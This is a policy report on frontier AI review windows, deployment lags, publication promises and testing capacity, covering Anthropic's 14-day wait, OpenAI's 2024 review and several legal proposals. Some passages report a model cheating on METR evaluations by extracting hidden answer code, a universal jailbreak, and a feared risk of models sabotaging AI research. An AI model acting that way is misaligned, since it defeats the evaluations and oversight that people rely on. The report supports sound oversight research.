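# Fixed review windows and published outcomes as commitments in frontier AI development

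## What these commitments are and why developers make them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and only a handful of companies build them. Some of these companies promise to hold each new model for a review window, a period fixed in advance during which the developer tests the model and blocks some use of it. They also make a publication promise, which is a commitment to make the test results public, usually by a date or event named beforehand. Most of these promises are voluntary, though California and the European Union now have rules that touch on them. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recently adopted a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it to work on later ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

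### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data (pretraining), then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each copy is called a checkpoint. Testers examine a particular checkpoint, and the developer may well keep training the model after testing begins.

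Internal deployment begins when a checkpoint works well enough for the company's own staff and systems to use it to write code, generate training data and run experiments. This stage commonly lasts weeks or months, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) describe in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April and released it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Internal use can also be permanent, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, and some models never leave the company that built them.

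Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Many reserve the term for models that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition because a model already on sale can still do privileged work inside the company, such as conducting AI research or maintaining the training infrastructure. The definition matters because a commitment that covers a model only until its public release no longer applies if the company then uses that model, with wider permissions than customers have, to build the next one.

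A company can delay a model's public release and its internal deployment independently. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing both kinds of delay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

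The developer's own teams do much of the testing. External evaluators, which are private or governmental bodies outside the company, also test the model; METR, a nonprofit, is one. Embedded evaluators do this from inside the company, with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about the pace of development. The developer reports its tests and safeguards in a system card published with the model.

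A company's safety framework is its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine include conditions for halting a deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. These conditions take effect only if the tests find something bad, whereas a review window applies whatever the tests show.

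### The six parts of a complete commitment

A developer that wants to write a promise an outsider could check has six things to settle:

- the trigger, meaning the event that starts the clock
- the length of the window
- the blocked use, meaning what nobody may do with the model while the clock runs
- the exit rule, meaning what must be true for the window to end and the blocked use to begin
- the publication promise
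- the exceptions

The following invented example has all six elements. A company commits to hold each new model for 30 days from the day it saves the final checkpoint. Until the hold ends, nobody outside the testing teams may use the model. The hold ends when the head of safety signs a finding that the model stays below the danger thresholds in the company's safety framework. The company publishes the test results within ten days of that signature. It may cut the hold short only to repair a security flaw in a model already in use, and it announces every such case.

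Without a trigger, the company can choose its own starting date afterward, perhaps counting days when it was still changing the model. If the commitment names no blocked use, engineers can give the model broad access to the codebase during the 30 days, and any harm from internal deployment would happen within the window. The exit rule is easy to forget because a number of days already looks like a rule. But a company that has promised only to wait 30 days can release the model on day 31 despite alarming results without breaking its promise. If it publishes nothing, outsiders have little way of telling how much of the promise it kept.

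Exceptions are harder to judge. A company that allows none will probably face a case, such as an urgent repair, where the responsible choice is to break its promise. But an exception that lets it depart from the schedule "where circumstances require" is so broad that the company has committed to very little.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard for answers about who controls frontier AI. It asks for a named person who is responsible for the decision, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has tried the stop, an honest statement saying so is acceptable. The named person matters most for the exit rule, because a rule such as "the company will satisfy itself that the model is safe" leaves nobody to ask afterwards.

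### Three promises that sound alike

News reports and company posts tend not to distinguish between a promise to wait at least X days, one to give testers X days, and one to publish within X days.

A company that promises to wait sets a minimum time before some use of the model can begin, without necessarily promising that any testing will happen in the meantime. When the blocked use is research on more capable models, as in Anthropic's case, the window is a waiting period, which some sources call a deployment lag.

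An access window is the fixed number of days that an external evaluator has to use a model before its release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The developer's own staff can use the model throughout that time. An access window also doesn't guarantee that anyone has time to consider the results. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developers should state how long their safety teams had to consider the findings before deployment, because in some past releases the teams had only hours or days.

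A promise to publish within X days sets a maximum delay, but doesn't require the developer to wait. Such deadlines are already common for incident reporting. As Delaney and colleagues note, California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. These reports go to the state rather than the public, but the deadline works the same way.

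Promises that specify a number of days can commit companies to very different things. Suppose three companies each have a model ready on Monday 1 June 2026. The first waits 30 days, gives no outsider access to the model and publishes nothing. The second gives external evaluators 20 business days, until 26 June, and releases the model the following Monday, but its own engineers use it from the first morning. The third releases its model on 1 June and publishes thorough test results on 10 June, within a 15-day deadline. Each company has kept its promise, but a reader who knew only the number of days could easily assume that any one of them had waited, given outsiders access and published results.

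### Why bind yourself before the results are in

Delaying a release costs developers money. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the policy writer Dean W. Ball argued that developers depend on the few months after a release to earn back their costs, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, and that every week of delay shortens that period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first.

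Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper, turned this pressure into a model of two rival firms. Each firm picks a release time t and earns

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

Here q(t) is the quality of the AI system, which rises with development time but at a slowing rate; v is what that quality is worth to customers; r is the rate at which the firm discounts later income; and s is the firm's market share. Whoever releases first gets a share α, which is more than half. If both firms plan to release on the same day, either one gains by releasing slightly earlier, because its quality hardly changes while its share jumps from a half to α. Both firms have this incentive, so the release date moves earlier until going first is no more profitable than following later with the smaller share.

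In Qi's worked case, quality is 1 − e^(−γt) and value equals quality. With γ = 1, r = 0.1 and α = 0.6, a firm with no rival would release at t = 2.4, but in a race the first release comes at about t = 0.72. A 60–40 split of the market is therefore enough to cut development time by about 70%. Both firms would earn more if both waited until 2.4 (about 0.36 each, against 0.29), but neither can trust the other to do so. Qi finds that voluntary commitments can sustain the later date if each firm can see the other's promise and detect a breach.

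Qi also finds that a delay imposed by law makes things worse. If firms must wait a fixed time after declaring a model finished, they declare it finished earlier, and the public gets a less developed model on the same date as before. The result assumes that work on the model stops at the declaration and that everybody already knows how good the model is. But developers use review windows because they do not know what the tests will show. Qi's warning therefore applies best when the company is not allowed to repair the model during the window and would release it whatever the testers found.

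Rivalry explains why a firm would want a promise, but not why it would fix the terms before seeing any results. One reason is that it would otherwise have to decide at a bad time, when the model is built, the launch is scheduled and the test results are open to argument. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges, which halt trading at a price level they had chosen earlier, when everyone was calm.

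These commitments also help outsiders judge a company's testing. If a company with no fixed review window releases a model after five days and says the results were clean, outsiders cannot tell whether they were clean or the testing was rushed. If it publishes results only when it chooses, they cannot tell why it has stayed silent. Once it has promised to publish by a certain day, silence after that day gives them reason to suspect a problem.

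All this depends on whether others believe the promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that whoever made it will follow through. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about promises between states, describes two ways to earn that belief: costly signals, and steps that make the forbidden action difficult or impossible. A company that gives up a month of revenue sends a costly signal, but it can still take the forbidden action because the weights are on its own servers and its managers can change the policy.

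Amodei claims a more commercial benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says many recruits chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, and that rivals grew much more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and he concedes that competition also drives a race to the bottom. Anthropic has both adopted and dropped commitments. In February 2026 it dropped an earlier pledge to pause scaling or delay deployment when safety measures lagged, and Qi quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. The 14 days it adopted in November are well short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei himself recommends. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats such reversals as the general weakness of voluntary commitments,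 because companies revise them on their own, and when one lowers its standards the others have a market reason to follow.

Companies often leave out parts of these commitments, perhaps because precise ones can reveal their release plans. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that developers state before training who will test the model and for how many weeks, so that others can later compare the plan with what happened. But he also notes that companies guard their release dates, because competitors could change their own plans to beat them. A company that publishes both what triggers its review and how long the review will last largely reveals its earliest launch date.

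### An early case: OpenAI's 90-day review of 2024

Frontier AI developers' promises to publish go back to July 2023, when seven companies agreed to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The number later rose to 15, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The companies undertook to publish a report on each significant new public release beyond the existing frontier, with no deadline and some discretion over reporting dangerous capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets them withhold details that would increase risk or give away disproportionately sensitive commercial information.

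A week later, on 28 May 2024, the board of OpenAI, one of the sixteen, formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to "evaluate and further develop" the company's processes and safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). The company was under criticism at the time. Jan Leike, a departing safety researcher, had accused it of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) observed that the committee included Sam Altman, the chief executive of the company it was to review.

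| Part | What OpenAI specified in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The committee's formation on 28 May |
| Length | 90 days, ending on 26 August |
| Blocked use | None; OpenAI had recently begun training its next frontier model |
| Exit rule | A procedure only: the committee gives its recommendations to the full board |
| Publication promise | A public update on the recommendations OpenAI adopts, after the board's review, with no date |
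| Exceptions | OpenAI will publish "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security" |

OpenAI specified exactly what would trigger the review and how long it would last, but left the other terms vague or unstated. The committee was to review the company's procedures, and OpenAI did not block any use of a model, so this was not a review window in the full sense. OpenAI also promised to publish only the recommendations it adopted, which meant it could reject one without disclosing it.

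OpenAI published the update in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) on 16 September 2024, 21 days after the review period ended. It wasn't late, because OpenAI had set no deadline for the board's part of the process. OpenAI also didn't say when the committee handed its work to the board, so readers can't confirm from the two posts that the review itself took 90 days. By then OpenAI had published a system card for a new model, o1-preview. Nothing in the May announcement required OpenAI to delay that model.

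In the update, OpenAI said it was adopting recommendations in five areas, including security and work with outside testers. It also turned the committee into an independent oversight body of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. The committee and the full board together gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns, a power that OpenAI (2025) restated the following February. This power applies to public release and partly defines when a delay ends, but it sets no minimum number of days.

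## When the clock starts, how long it runs and what it blocks

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic set a specific number of days. On 30 November 2026, it committed to keeping any model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" out of "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days after training it. The commitment covers research inside the company, not release. The wording comes from Amodei's second essay, and *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reprints the passage.

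### Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days proposed for law

Amodei presents the wait as an experiment that may grow longer. The wait came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Earlier in November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026).

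The commitment blocks only one use of a new model. From the first day, Anthropic's staff may use the model for alignment research, security monitoring or work on customer products. The commitment doesn't stop the company from selling the model or require any particular test during the 14 days.

The boundary of the blocked use is hard to define. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement, using AI models to improve the next generation, as a spectrum. At the mild end, AI companies have for years used models to make their chips' arithmetic more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the far end, a future model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor would do the same. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks no company should attempt it. The waiting period is meant to draw a line somewhere in between, but under the 14-day commitment,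 Anthropic decides when ordinary engineering becomes research "aimed at" better models.

For legislation, Amodei proposes a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. It would apply to "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities", and during the wait no company could use such a model to "enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". Anthropic's own promise depends on the purpose of the research, whereas the legal proposal seems to depend on the effect of the model's work. An engineer who asks a new model to tidy up shared training code, with no thought of the next model, might keep Anthropic's promise but break the proposed law. An agency could also lengthen the legal wait against a company's wishes, while Anthropic alone decides whether to keep or change its 14-day wait.

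### Which checkpoint starts the clock

A model changes throughout training, so a rule that counts days must specify which version it counts from. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) lists three possible starting points: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one the company deploys.

A promised 30-day wait can end before the model is finished if the clock starts at the first usable checkpoint. If a company saves that checkpoint on 1 April and finishes training on 1 June, the wait ends on 1 May. The company can then use the finished model on the day training ends, even though its testers spent their 30 days on a weaker version.

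Counting from the final checkpoint avoids this, but the company decides which checkpoint is final. It could declare training complete on 1 June, start the clock, and keep adjusting the weights until the last day of the wait. A phrase like "after training" is even more ambiguous, because developers train in stages. A company could count from the end of pretraining and spend the next two weeks teaching the model to follow instructions, which it would have done anyway, so the wait would add almost no delay. This could happen without bad faith, since two teams in the same company could disagree about when training ended.

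Restarting the clock whenever the weights change would close the loophole, and California's SB 27 would count from the last change, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). But if testers find a flaw on day 13 of a 14-day wait, repairing it would start another 14-day wait, so the company has a reason to leave the flaw alone or cover it with a filter outside the model.

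The "sufficiently similar" option would let developers make small repairs without a new waiting period. Someone has to judge whether the repaired model is similar enough, and benchmark scores may not show this, because a short round of extra training can change a model's behaviour without changing its scores much. The option works best when someone other than the developer makes that judgement.

Wang's preferred rule avoids the question by giving every checkpoint its own clock. The developer files a hash of a checkpoint with an auditor, and nobody may use that checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until X calendar days later. Meanwhile, the developer keeps training and filing new checkpoints. With a 10-day wait and one filing a week, staff would always use a version 10 to 17 days old. A late change to the weights produces a new checkpoint with a new hash, and the developer can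 keep using the older one while the new one waits.

### Which models have to wait

Anthropic's commitment covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", without saying whose frontier. If the frontier is the best model anywhere, a company in second place could build a model much stronger than its last one without having to wait. If it is the company's own best model, the rule applies more often, but the company still chooses the measure. A model that is excellent at running machine-learning experiments but mediocre at everything else might not raise an overall score, even though a wait on AI research should apply to it.

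A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose a rule covers any model that scores at least 10 points above its predecessor on some index, and the current model scores 100. A company that builds models scoring 108, 116 and 124 in turn has improved by 24 points without triggering a wait.

Wang's coverage rule deals with this by comparing new models with the last model *to complete its wait*. The rule covers a whole model family as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than that baseline. In the example, the model scoring 116 is 16 points above the baseline, so the company has to wait. The rule includes checkpoints from every stage of training, so a company can't use a half-trained model on the grounds that it isn't finished.

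A capability floor would exempt the many weaker models that pose little danger. The developer will usually be the first to measure whether a model is "substantially more capable". Wang's proposal would penalize a developer that declares a model exempt and later finds that it wasn't, but she leaves the penalty undecided. A modest fine would be worth paying for a company that gains two weeks on its rivals by underestimating its own model.

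### Release, internal use or further training

A wait could block public release, internal deployment or the training of later checkpoints. Developers have most often delayed public releases, which outsiders can easily see. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for looking earlier, citing misuse and misalignment during internal use and the theft of stored weights. Delaying use doesn't reduce the risk of theft, because the weights are on the company's servers from the day it saves them.

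Blocking only public release can also widen the gap between what a company has and what everyone else can see. *Beware delaying public deployment* advises against delaying release unless the developer also delays development and internal deployment. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months while its own staff used it.

Blocking internal deployment also keeps the model away from the company's code and research. The protection depends on which uses the rule covers. Wang would forbid every use except safety testing, while Anthropic forbids only research on more capable models. Under Anthropic's rule, a model with an undetected fault can still write product code and handle company data from the first day. This narrower rule disrupts the company's work less and addresses the worry that a new model will immediately start improving its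 successor, but it does little to isolate the model.

The restriction also applies only to Anthropic. If the company sells a new model on day one, customers can use it for capability research while Anthropic's engineers still may not. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, therefore distinguish "internal-only" lags from "uniform" ones, which also cover outside use.

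Blocking further training would be the most drastic restriction, and Wang decided against it. Under her rule, continuing to train a checkpoint's own weights doesn't count as using it. If sending a checkpoint to the testers stopped the training run, a developer would send fewer of them, and the testers would see less of how the model develops. A pause would also create an algorithmic overhang, because researchers would keep finding better methods during the pause and apply them all together when training resumed. The next model would then be a bigger jump than it otherwise would have been.

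During any of these waits, a company can continue its capability research with the previous model, which has already cleared review, and staff can prepare experiments for the new one. The rules allow this, and it is much of the reason that the delay a wait causes is shorter than the wait itself.

### Days, conditions and emergencies

Anyone who knows the start date can check a window set as a number of days, but the right number depends on what testers have to look for. Evaluating a substantially novel system often takes at least 20 business days, a figure given in both the EU code and the AEF-1 standard of 2025, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A window of 14 calendar days contains only ten business days, half that figure.

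Wang's proposal would have a legislature set the minimum review window, starting at 10 calendar days and possibly rising to 90. Ten calendar days is six to eight business days, depending on the weekday it starts, which is even shorter than Anthropic's window, though Wang's blocks far more. She expects the minimum to rise because more capable models have problems that take longer to bring out. Some appear only when many copies of a model work together, during very long tasks, or once a model has built up memories.

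In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a much longer delay in *How to pace the US frontier*. Their best guess is that companies should wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research and development. They argue that this would slow progress and also postpone the point at which models could sabotage AI research or align the next model to themselves.

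A rule can also end the wait when a condition is met instead of on a set date. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (2026), Jacob Brinton proposes letting companies use only publicly released models for internal research. He calculates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index in METR's report. His rule would close that gap, and an outsider could easily see whether a model was on sale. The rule would also give a company a strong reason to release early, since each day it held a model back out of caution about the public would delay the model's use in research by a day. Brinton doesn't think the rule alone would slow development enough.

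Safety conditions are harder to game by rushing, but someone has to judge whether the model meets them, which leaves more room to game them by argument. Requiring a minimum number of days as well would give some protection against both problems.

| Proposal | What starts the clock | How long it runs | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitment | End of training | 14 days | Research aimed at more capable models |
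| Amodei's proposed law | End of training | 60 to 90 days at first | Enhancing future frontier models |
| Wang | Filing each checkpoint's hash | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing |
| Lifland and colleagues | End of training | Perhaps 9 months | AI research and development |
| Brinton | No clock | Until public release | Internal research and development |

An emergency will eventually arise during any fixed wait. Wang's example is a harmful model that is already causing damage when the developer has just trained a patched version that could counter it. In her scheme, the auditor could authorise early use of one named checkpoint solely to respond to that incident, and the body that sets the rules would have to confirm or revoke the permission within a set number of days. This is much narrower than a general exception for urgent cases. A company could still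 try to define the incident too broadly, but it could not move the whole model family into ordinary use.

### How much delay a wait buys

A 60-day wait may delay advanced AI by more or less than 60 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. This reduces the delay, but a company has to wait again for each new model, so the delays accumulate.

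A formula shows how little a single wait may cost. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a new model increased research labour (human and AI) by a quarter, progress would speed up by a factor of 1.25^0.55, or about 1.13. The company would therefore lose roughly seven days of progress by holding the model back for 60 days, and less than two by holding it back for 14.

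The cost grows as AI improves faster, because the permitted model then falls further behind during the same number of days. To see this in its simplest form, suppose that the speed of research depends only on the capability C of the best model that researchers may use. With a wait of L days, they are using the capability of L days ago:

dC/dt = k × C(t − L)

Without a wait, capability doubles every (ln 2)/k days. With one it still grows exponentially, but at a lower rate g, which satisfies g = k × e^(−gL). Solving for g gives these doubling times:

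| Doubling time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 360 days | about 370 days | about 400 days |
| 60 days | about 69 days | about 94 days |
| 15 days | about 23 days | about 41 days |

A 60-day wait slows capability growth by about a tenth when capability takes a year to double. The same wait makes each doubling take nearly three times as long when capability would otherwise double every 15 days. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei, who calls this "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The equation behind these numbers leaves out human researchers and limits on compute, so they show only how the effect varies with the pace of progress.

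The published estimates come from a much more detailed model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the delay to a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the top humans at AI research and fully automates it, and to a top-expert-dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the project's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

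| Wait | Superhuman AI researcher | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The figures of "two months" and "126 days" differ because the modellers were measuring to different milestones. By a later milestone, more models have had to wait and progress is faster. The figures also don't confirm one another, since they come from the same group's modelling. If that modelling is wrong about how strongly AI speeds up research, all of them are wrong.

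Lifland's numbers are medians of wide distributions, and he calls some of the assumptions generous. For the 60-to-90-day estimate, he assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. For the 14-day estimate, he assumes the wait stays in force throughout the takeoff, the period when AI rapidly accelerates its own development. But Anthropic has promised to wait only for models that advance the frontier, and it can end the experiment whenever it likes. Lifland's modelling gives a median delay of only two or three days from Anthropic's separate six-week postponement of pretraining, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

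In his first essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude from their results that his current proposals would not provide that much extra time.

### Is 14 days worth having?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the offer is close to worthless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He considers even this optimistic, because there may be fewer than six generations and because the waits add 84 days only if no progress happens during them. Gould and Bostock, who assume that research continues during the waits, estimate 37 days.

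Häggström's deeper objection, which doesn't depend on the arithmetic, is that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei recommends a longer wait for everyone but, as Häggström reads him, won't adopt one without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström adds that Anthropic could abandon the project. Amodei rejects the premise. He considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

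Lifland shares much of Häggström's alarm and would prefer a pause as soon as possible, but he calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. To enforce even a short wait, Anthropic has to decide which tasks count as capability research, stop its staff from using the new model for them, and notice when somebody does anyway. A 90-day wait would require the same steps, and it is better to discover in a two-week trial that the categories don't work.

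The practice argument seems right but limited, because a fortnight will teach Anthropic much less about the commercial strain of a longer wait, during which a rival may release a better model. Other companies and legislators can learn from the experiment only if Anthropic reports how it went. Amodei says he hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time, and that would be a natural occasion to report the results.

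### Waits against limits on research compute

The main alternative is a cap on the share of a company's computing power that it spends on making models more capable. A cap leaves researchers free to use their newest model but gives them less compute for training and experiments. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate this with a company that cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

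That is far more than the two to five months that Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day wait, but a 15% cap is a much harsher measure. In Greenblatt's formula, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% of the total, with labour unchanged, slows progress to about 52% of its former speed. That slowdown applies from the first day, whereas the 60-day wait in the earlier example slowed progress by only about 12% while it lasted. Something like the nine-month lag would be a fairer comparison for the 15% cap.

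How well a cap works depends partly on why research has sped up. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have bought more research compute to match its more productive researchers, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. If so, a rule that restricts only AI labour misses a large part of the cause. But if companies bought the extra compute because AI had made their researchers more productive, holding back new models would also give them less reason to buy it.

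Lifland and Dean think caps are about as good as waits or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. Ideally, they would use both, with the cap slowing progress immediately and the wait slowing it over the longer term. In August, by contrast, Lifland and colleagues recommended choosing either compute allocations or a limit on the models used for AI research. Their compute option might reserve 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for transparent safety research, leaving 5% for everything else.

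Lifland and Dean define a lag in two ways. Under the first, companies may use only models that are at least X months old. Under the second, they may use only models no more capable than those they had X months ago. The second version would let a company replace an old model with an equally capable new one that needs less compute to run. Its researchers could then get more AI labour from the same computers, so the lag would limit the quality of that labour but not its quantity. A cap that included the compute used to run AI researchers would limit the quantity too.

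A company could evade either policy by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that even a rule delaying internal deployment therefore needs an independent check on how the company uses its compute.

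## What testing can find in a window of a given length

A waiting period slows a company down even if nobody tests anything during it. Whether it also uncovers problems depends on what testers can finish in 14 or 90 days, and more computers speed up only some of their work.

### What fills the time

Before they can start, testers need a working connection to the model, the tools it will use in practice and often a special version of it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the company supplied the final checkpoint, a second version with its guardrails off, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a setup guide for its coding software.

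The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. A model may fail a task only because the prompt was poor or a tool was broken, and a determined attacker would fix both. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of member practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes teams that try different prompts and tools, allow more reasoning, and keep test-only versions of a model that refuse fewer requests. Testers can sometimes estimate how much elicitation will add when a model is a small improvement over the last one, but a large jump may need new experiments.

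Testers then run the tests and read the transcripts, and what they find there can greatly change the result. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds in half its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

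A window long enough to find a flaw may still be too short to confirm the repair, because evaluators have to repeat part of their work after a fix. The UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, needed six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past a model's safeguards) for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute could not properly test the final configuration.

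The Forum says that automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Harder assessments test whether a model removes a particular obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. These take a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a danger threshold, and longer if the first results are worrying.

### How many trials it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of tasks and testers run n independent trials. Each trial passes without a failure with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

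1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, testers need (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p, so testers need about 3/p trials.

Testers need about 15,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 of 5,000 tasks. If each trial takes half an hour and they run 200 at once, the testing takes 37.5 hours. With 2,000 at once, it would take about four hours.

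If the testers kept 200 trials running at a time for 14 days, they would complete 134,400 and could expect to catch failures as rare as 1 in 45,000. In 90 days they would reach about 1 in 288,000. They could get the same result in 14 days with six or seven times as many computers, so finding rare failures in short tasks is a weak reason for a long window.

Public use involves far more trials than testing does. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That model would give an average of one harmful answer a day.

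The 3/p rule assumes that testers recognise every failure they see. If they miss half, they need twice as many trials. Reviewing 15,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take a person 2,500 hours, so developers use other models for much of the grading, and those models make mistakes too.

It also assumes that the trials are independent. Running the same 50 tasks 300 times each produces 15,000 attempts, but it cannot reveal a failure that only a 51st task would trigger. Repetition is still useful because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. Testers need both varied tasks and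 repeated trials, but more of one leaves less computing time for the other.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

Several groups have tried to learn more from fewer trials. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce bad behaviour, even if the sampled answers were fine. They turned each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. The highest scores in a set of queries grow roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers could fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a much larger deployment.

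In one study, misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to estimate the risk at 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That is impressive for such a small sample, but a tenfold error is large for a decision about whether to release a model. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

Angell and colleagues make rare failures common and then correct for having done so. They alter a model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version, sample its answers, and weight each harmful answer by

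(probability that the original model gives it) / (probability that the unsafe version gives it)

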